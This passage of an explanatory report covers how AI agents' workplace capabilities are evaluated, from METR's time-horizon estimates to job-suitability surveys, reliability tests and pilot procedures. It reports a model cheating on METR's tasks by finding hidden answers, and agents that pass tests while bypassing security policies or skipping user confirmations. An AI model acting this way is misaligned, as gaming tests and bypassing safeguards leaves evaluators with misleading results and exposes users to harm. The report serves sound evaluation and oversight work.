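| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says that it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

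Users would usually want cheating counted as failure, because real work seldom has a hidden answer to find. But if the model could have solved some of these tasks honestly, counting them as failures understates what it can do. Leaving them out doesn't solve the problem, since it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a company's own instructions might raise or lower the rate.

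*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends examining how agents reached their results. An agent may pass a test while bypassing a security policy or skipping a confirmation a real user would insist on. It may also do most of a hard task well and get no credit because the final result is wrong. A battery that records only passes and fails would miss both cases.

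Sometimes a benchmark's answer key is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. Accuracy was significantly higher on those 26 than on the full set. An analyst who inferred capability profiles from the full set would have blamed some of the benchmark's errors on the agents.

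*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that correct answers can be the wrong goal and that evaluators should ask whether a system improves people's learning and decisions over time. For example, an AI tutor might solve every exercise correctly without helping its pupils learn anything.

### How much a job requires

To find out what jobs require, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six areas of work, including warehousing, programming and customer service. They received 539 responses and kept 410 after quality checks. Each respondent chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that included researching, checking and coding. For each chosen activity, they picked five capabilities for an imaginary robot helper and divided 100 points among those capabilities.

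The researchers turned the average points into the weights of their suitability score. For each activity, the weights, w_k, add up to 1, and with the standard settings the score is:

suitability = Σ w_k c_k

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, with scores of about 4.1 to 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash followed with about 3.3 to 4.1, and the other four systems scored between 1.7 and 3.4. The order hardly depends on the activity, because employees gave most of the weight to planning, language and several kinds of memory for almost every activity. The survey therefore adds little when choosing between these six systems, since an unweighted average of each system's capabilities puts the same two at the top.

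The survey also asked which capabilities matter, but not what level of each the work demands. A receptionist and a court interpreter might both give half their points to language, although the interpreter needs a much higher level of it. Suppose language and planning have equal weight in an activity. System A has levels of 5 and 1, and system B has 3 and 3, so both have a suitability of 3. The table shows their chances of success on two tasks under Prunty and colleagues' measurement model, with τ = 1 and an intercept of 0.

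| Demands of the task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Language 4, planning 1 | 59% | 41% |
| Language 1, planning 3 | 21% | 64% |

Prunty and colleagues say explicitly that the scores only compare systems and don't give probabilities of success. Their simulation recovered the order of suitability well, but it can't provide those probabilities because it compared inferred scores with true scores and didn't simulate any work.

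Employees may also overlook capabilities they use without thinking. They seldom chose object permanence, spatial reasoning or metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), and Prunty and colleagues suspect this is because such abilities work automatically. Four of the six systems have their lowest capability estimate in object permanence, so the suitability scores may give very little weight to a serious weakness. Respondents from partner companies and those recruited online gave similar answers, with an average correlation of 0.80 across activities. This agreement shows that the answers are stable, but both groups could easily overlook the same capabilities.

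Even a perfect account of the abilities people need for a job might not apply to AI. Prunty and colleagues give the example of coding, where human programmers rely heavily on planning and on memory for procedures, while AI systems may succeed by matching patterns. They say that only deployment results can show where requirements based on people are misleading for AI.

They also illustrate how one company could use the scores. Thirty-five employees of "Company X" completed the survey, and the researchers plotted the importance of each activity against its average suitability for the six systems. Communicating and researching were the best opportunities for AI, while problem solving and computer use were important but less suitable. The researchers used the median to separate high from low suitability, so about half the activities would be rated high even if every system performed all of them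 poorly. They acknowledge that the categories are relative and suggest that companies could set fixed thresholds instead. To set one sensibly, a company would need to know what success rate a given score corresponds to.

Scores can still rank systems usefully when their absolute values are wrong. In three *OWE-Bench* tasks, the scores on the example cases were 13 to 19 points too high, but picking by those scores still captured 66% to 83% of the gain from a perfect choice. The order of systems by suitability is also fairly stable. When Prunty and colleagues varied how far strengths can make up for weaknesses, an average of nearly 12 of the 15 pairs of systems kept their order. The scores are therefore a reasonable way to decide which systems to try first.

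### Results in the field

*Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, October 2025) is based on AISI's interviews with experts and review of the literature. AISI's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, reports that AI systems struggled in messy, realistic settings. One example is Project Vend, in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine, which failed to make a profit. Project Vend is weak evidence about current systems, which are much more capable than those of 2025. It also involved only one business, and nobody had used a capability profile to forecast the result.

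Rabanser and colleagues offer more systematic evidence from 15 models released over 24 months. They tested the models on the 26 τ-bench tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark that involves web browsing and file handling. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time. These are still benchmark tests, but they include some of the variation that real users and software would introduce.

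Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The models mostly coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so.

To measure consistency on a task, Rabanser and colleagues use the share of runs that succeed, p:

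consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always passes or always fails a task scores 1, and one that passes four times out of five scores 0.36. With only five runs, an agent that passes at random half the time would still score 0.20 on average, so a score near 0.20 is effectively the low end of the scale.

Repeated runs could also test the measurement model. If the logistic formula is right, a system should be least consistent on tasks whose demands are close to its capabilities, and more consistent on much easier or harder ones. Rabanser and colleagues didn't find this pattern across GAIA's three difficulty levels. For most models, consistency steadily rose or fell as the tasks got harder. The formula could still be right if all three levels lie on the same side of a model's capability. A better test would be to run items with known demands several times each, which wouldn't require a new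 battery.

OpenAI has compared forecasts from its simulations with real use. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered forecasts of how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour would occur. It also made retrospective forecasts for other models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast was 15 or about 7. According to OpenAI, the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. When the rate of a behaviour changed substantially after a release, the simulations predicted the new rate better than OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did.

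To find where the errors came from, OpenAI also simulated a model already in use and compared the result with that model's real behaviour. Since the model was the same, any difference had to come from the simulated environment. These differences accounted for a large part of the error, especially in the worst forecasts, while changes in what users asked for accounted for less. A forecast can therefore go badly wrong because the surrounding software differs, even with the right model and real conversations.

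Outside evaluators don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. With 100,000 conversations from the public collection WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

These forecasts concern misbehaviour, and forecasting it well doesn't show that anyone can forecast success at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Prunty and colleagues haven't yet compared their profiles with results from real workplaces.

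### Piloting and repeating

Prunty and colleagues see their suitability scores as a guide to what is worth piloting. They compare them to an aptitude test, which can help an employer shortlist applicants but doesn't replace a probationary period. A pilot can also provide the real tasks and user judgements that the profile lacks. It could go like this:

1. **Collect tasks.** Gather a few hundred real tasks and rate their demands with the battery's rubrics. Set aside any with demands that the battery didn't cover.
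2. **Forecast.** Profile the whole system, including its tools, and write down its chance of success on each task.
3. **Supervise.** Let the system do the tasks while people check its work before it takes effect. They decide what counts as a success.
4. **Compare.** Set the predicted failures beside the observed ones, by type as well as by number.
5. **Extend or go back.** Reduce the checking only for the types of task where the forecasts held up.

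The comparison by type is important because a wrong profile can predict the right total. Suppose the profile gives the system a 98% chance of success on each of 100 simple tasks and an 82% chance on each of 100 tasks that require planning. It predicts 2 failures on the simple tasks and 18 on the others. If the pilot finds 10 failures on each type, the total of 20 matches the prediction. But if the forecasts were right, 10 or more failures on the simple tasks would happen less than once in 10,000 pilots. Something other than planning is causing failures, and the company should find out what it is before removing any checks.

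Many companies already do parts of this. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies evaluated their agents without benchmark tasks. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. In a wider survey, only 39% of teams compared their agents with existing software or human work. A common approach in the case studies was to start with a small set of questions with agreed answers, then add real interactions and have experts review them. To test a profile with such a set, a team would only have to rate the demands and write down its forecasts beforehand.

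A pilot provides little evidence about rare failures. If a system completes 300 tasks without a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. Evaluators still have to look for such failures deliberately, and the system shouldn't have permission to do things that nobody can undo.

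The more a system does unsupervised, the better its results must be. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to normal use, with stricter levels for agents that act on their own. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant if someone checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. The researchers also report safety separately from the other measures, because a good average can hide occasional catastrophic failures.

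The company should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model, a tool or the instructions. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating tests over time, since databases and data formats change even when the agent doesn't. With the records from the pilot, the company can run the same tasks through the new version, which takes less work and makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old version passed 270 of 300 tasks and the new one passes 261, failing 12 that the old one had passed and passing 3 that it had failed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 4% of the time. With a separate set of 300 tasks for each version, a difference of at least nine passes would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The company should still add new tasks regularly, because people may ask for different things once they learn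 what the system can do.
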